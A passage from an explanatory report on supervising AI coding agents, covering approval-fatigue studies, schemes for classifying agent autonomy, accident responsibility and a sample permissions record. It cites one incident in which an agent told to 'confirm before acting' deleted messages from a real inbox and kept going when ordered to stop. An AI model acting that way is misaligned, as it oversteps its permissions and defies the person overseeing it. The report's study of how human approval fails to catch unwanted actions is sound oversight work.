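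In Yan's main experiment, fewer requests did not make people more careful. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others set rules in advance for types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They mostly chose "ask" and then said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under the rules, people had approved 133.

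If the coding company's reviewer did 20 points worse in Setting B than in Setting A, they would catch only 30%, and 0.42 irreversible faults a day would get through. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer requests caused the drop, and 18 actions are too few to tire a reviewer much. The company still can't take the 90% for granted.

Expertise in code may not solve the problem either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without checking it closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code they review.

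The assumed 5% rate of irreversible actions may be too high. Anthropic used its own model to judge its customers' agent actions and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the coding agent would take two or three irreversible actions a day, and the reviewer could spend over ten minutes on each without exceeding Setting B's 30 minutes.

### Four classifications of the same agent

| Scheme | Setting A | Setting B |
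|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' roles | Closest to Level 1, operator | Level 4, approver |
| Capability and permission | C4, A3 | C4, A3 |
| Duty | "You supervise": read every request | "You supervise": read 15 requests and check the other changes later |
| Profile with operating conditions | Nothing runs without approval | 285 actions run without approval, and the company can undo them for 30 days (assumed) |

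Feng and colleagues' roles separate the two settings most clearly. Setting A fits Level 1 only loosely, because a Level 1 user does the planning and this agent plans its own work. A buyer learns roughly how often the agent will interrupt staff, but might wrongly assume that Level 1 is safer. The role names may not help much. When Wu and colleagues tried these roles in a draft of their survey, developers found them slow and difficult to interpret, so the team replaced them with a simple scale.

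ExxonMobil's *Separating Capability from Permission* rates the agent C4 and A3 in both settings. The agent is C4 because it can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. A3 requires a safeguard on every action, which Setting A provides through approvals alone and Setting B through approvals and reversals. A regulator can test the A3 rating by looking for an irreversible action that ran with no approval or other safeguard. The ratings don't reflect that one reviewer has 20 times as many requests as the other.

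The duty is also the same in both settings, since the person has to catch the agent's mistakes. In Setting B, reversible faults are still running, and somebody has to find them before the backups expire. The setting therefore shouldn't be labelled "You can leave", even though the agent waits for an answer before doing anything irreversible.

The profile is longer, but it contains the facts that distinguish the settings. Of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ratings, only autonomy should change between settings, because the agent's tools, goals and range of skills stay the same. The profile's operating conditions add what the agent can access and how long the company has to undo its work.

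| Scheme | What a buyer learns | What a regulator learns | What an accident investigator learns | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | How involved staff will be | Whether people approve all actions or only some | The user's intended role | Whether users catch faults |
| Capability and permission | Whether the agent could do more than it may | Which safeguards each action needs | Whether an action broke the permission rule | The reviewer's workload |
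| Duty | What job to give staff | Whether the instructions match that job | Who had to watch | Whether that person could do it |
| Profile with conditions | What the agent can reach and change | Which limits to test | Whether the agent stayed within them | The catch rate, unless the company measures it |

Suppose the agent deletes a table of customer records after a reviewer in Setting A clicks "approve". An investigator who knows only that the user was an "operator" may blame the reviewer. Under Koopman's 2021 guide, a supervising driver would be responsible for safety unless the car did something dangerous that a reasonable driver could not have stopped. To apply that test here, the investigator needs to know whether the screen identified the table and warned that there was no backup, and how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day.

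### A record to copy

The record below is for Setting B, and all its details are assumed. It lists the agent's task separately from its permissions because an agent may be allowed to do something its user never intended. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, drawing on interviews and a survey of software practitioners. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may be tired of being asked.

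The company should enforce the permissions through the agent's account and the release system. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

The measured results need regular updating. Catching 18 of 20 planted faults is a 90% catch rate, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%.

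| Entry | Example for Setting B (assumed) |
|---|---|
| **Agent version** | Bug-fixing agent 4.2, with the model, instructions and tools listed on 1 December 2026 |
| **Task** | Fix the tickets assigned to it, and add no new features |
| **Permissions** | May edit and test code without asking. Must ask before deleting data, releasing code, contacting customers or doing anything else that nobody can undo. May never read passwords or change its own permissions. |
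| **Who can change permissions** | The head of engineering, in writing. Repeated approvals change nothing. |
| **Operating conditions** | One code repository and a test copy of the database, on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00, with at most 300 actions a day |
| **Who watches** | A named reviewer and a deputy, each with at most 20 requests a day. The reviewer also checks all unapproved changes by 17:00. |
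| **What the reviewer sees** | The original ticket, the exact command, the earlier steps that affect it, and whether anyone can undo it |
| **Warning** | The agent sends a message before each action that needs approval, and asks again if the command changes after approval |
| **Safe default** | With no answer, the agent leaves the action undone and keeps waiting. After two hours it alerts the deputy. It completes or reverses any half-finished change before it pauses. |
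| **If the reviewer refuses** | The reviewer states whether the refusal covers one command or the whole approach |
| **Undoing mistakes** | The company keeps earlier versions for 30 days and tests restoring them every month |
| **Measured results** | The reviewer caught 18 of 20 planted faults. The software wrongly marked 1 of 50 irreversible test actions as reversible. |
| **Responsible party** | The head of engineering answers for permissions and staffing, the supplier for labels and the approval screen, and the reviewer for requests they had the time and information to judge |
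| **What triggers a review** | A new model, tool, instruction or database; a catch rate below 80%; any irreversible fault, or any irreversible action that ran without approval; more than 10% of reversible faults found after the daily check; or more than 20 requests a day for one reviewer |
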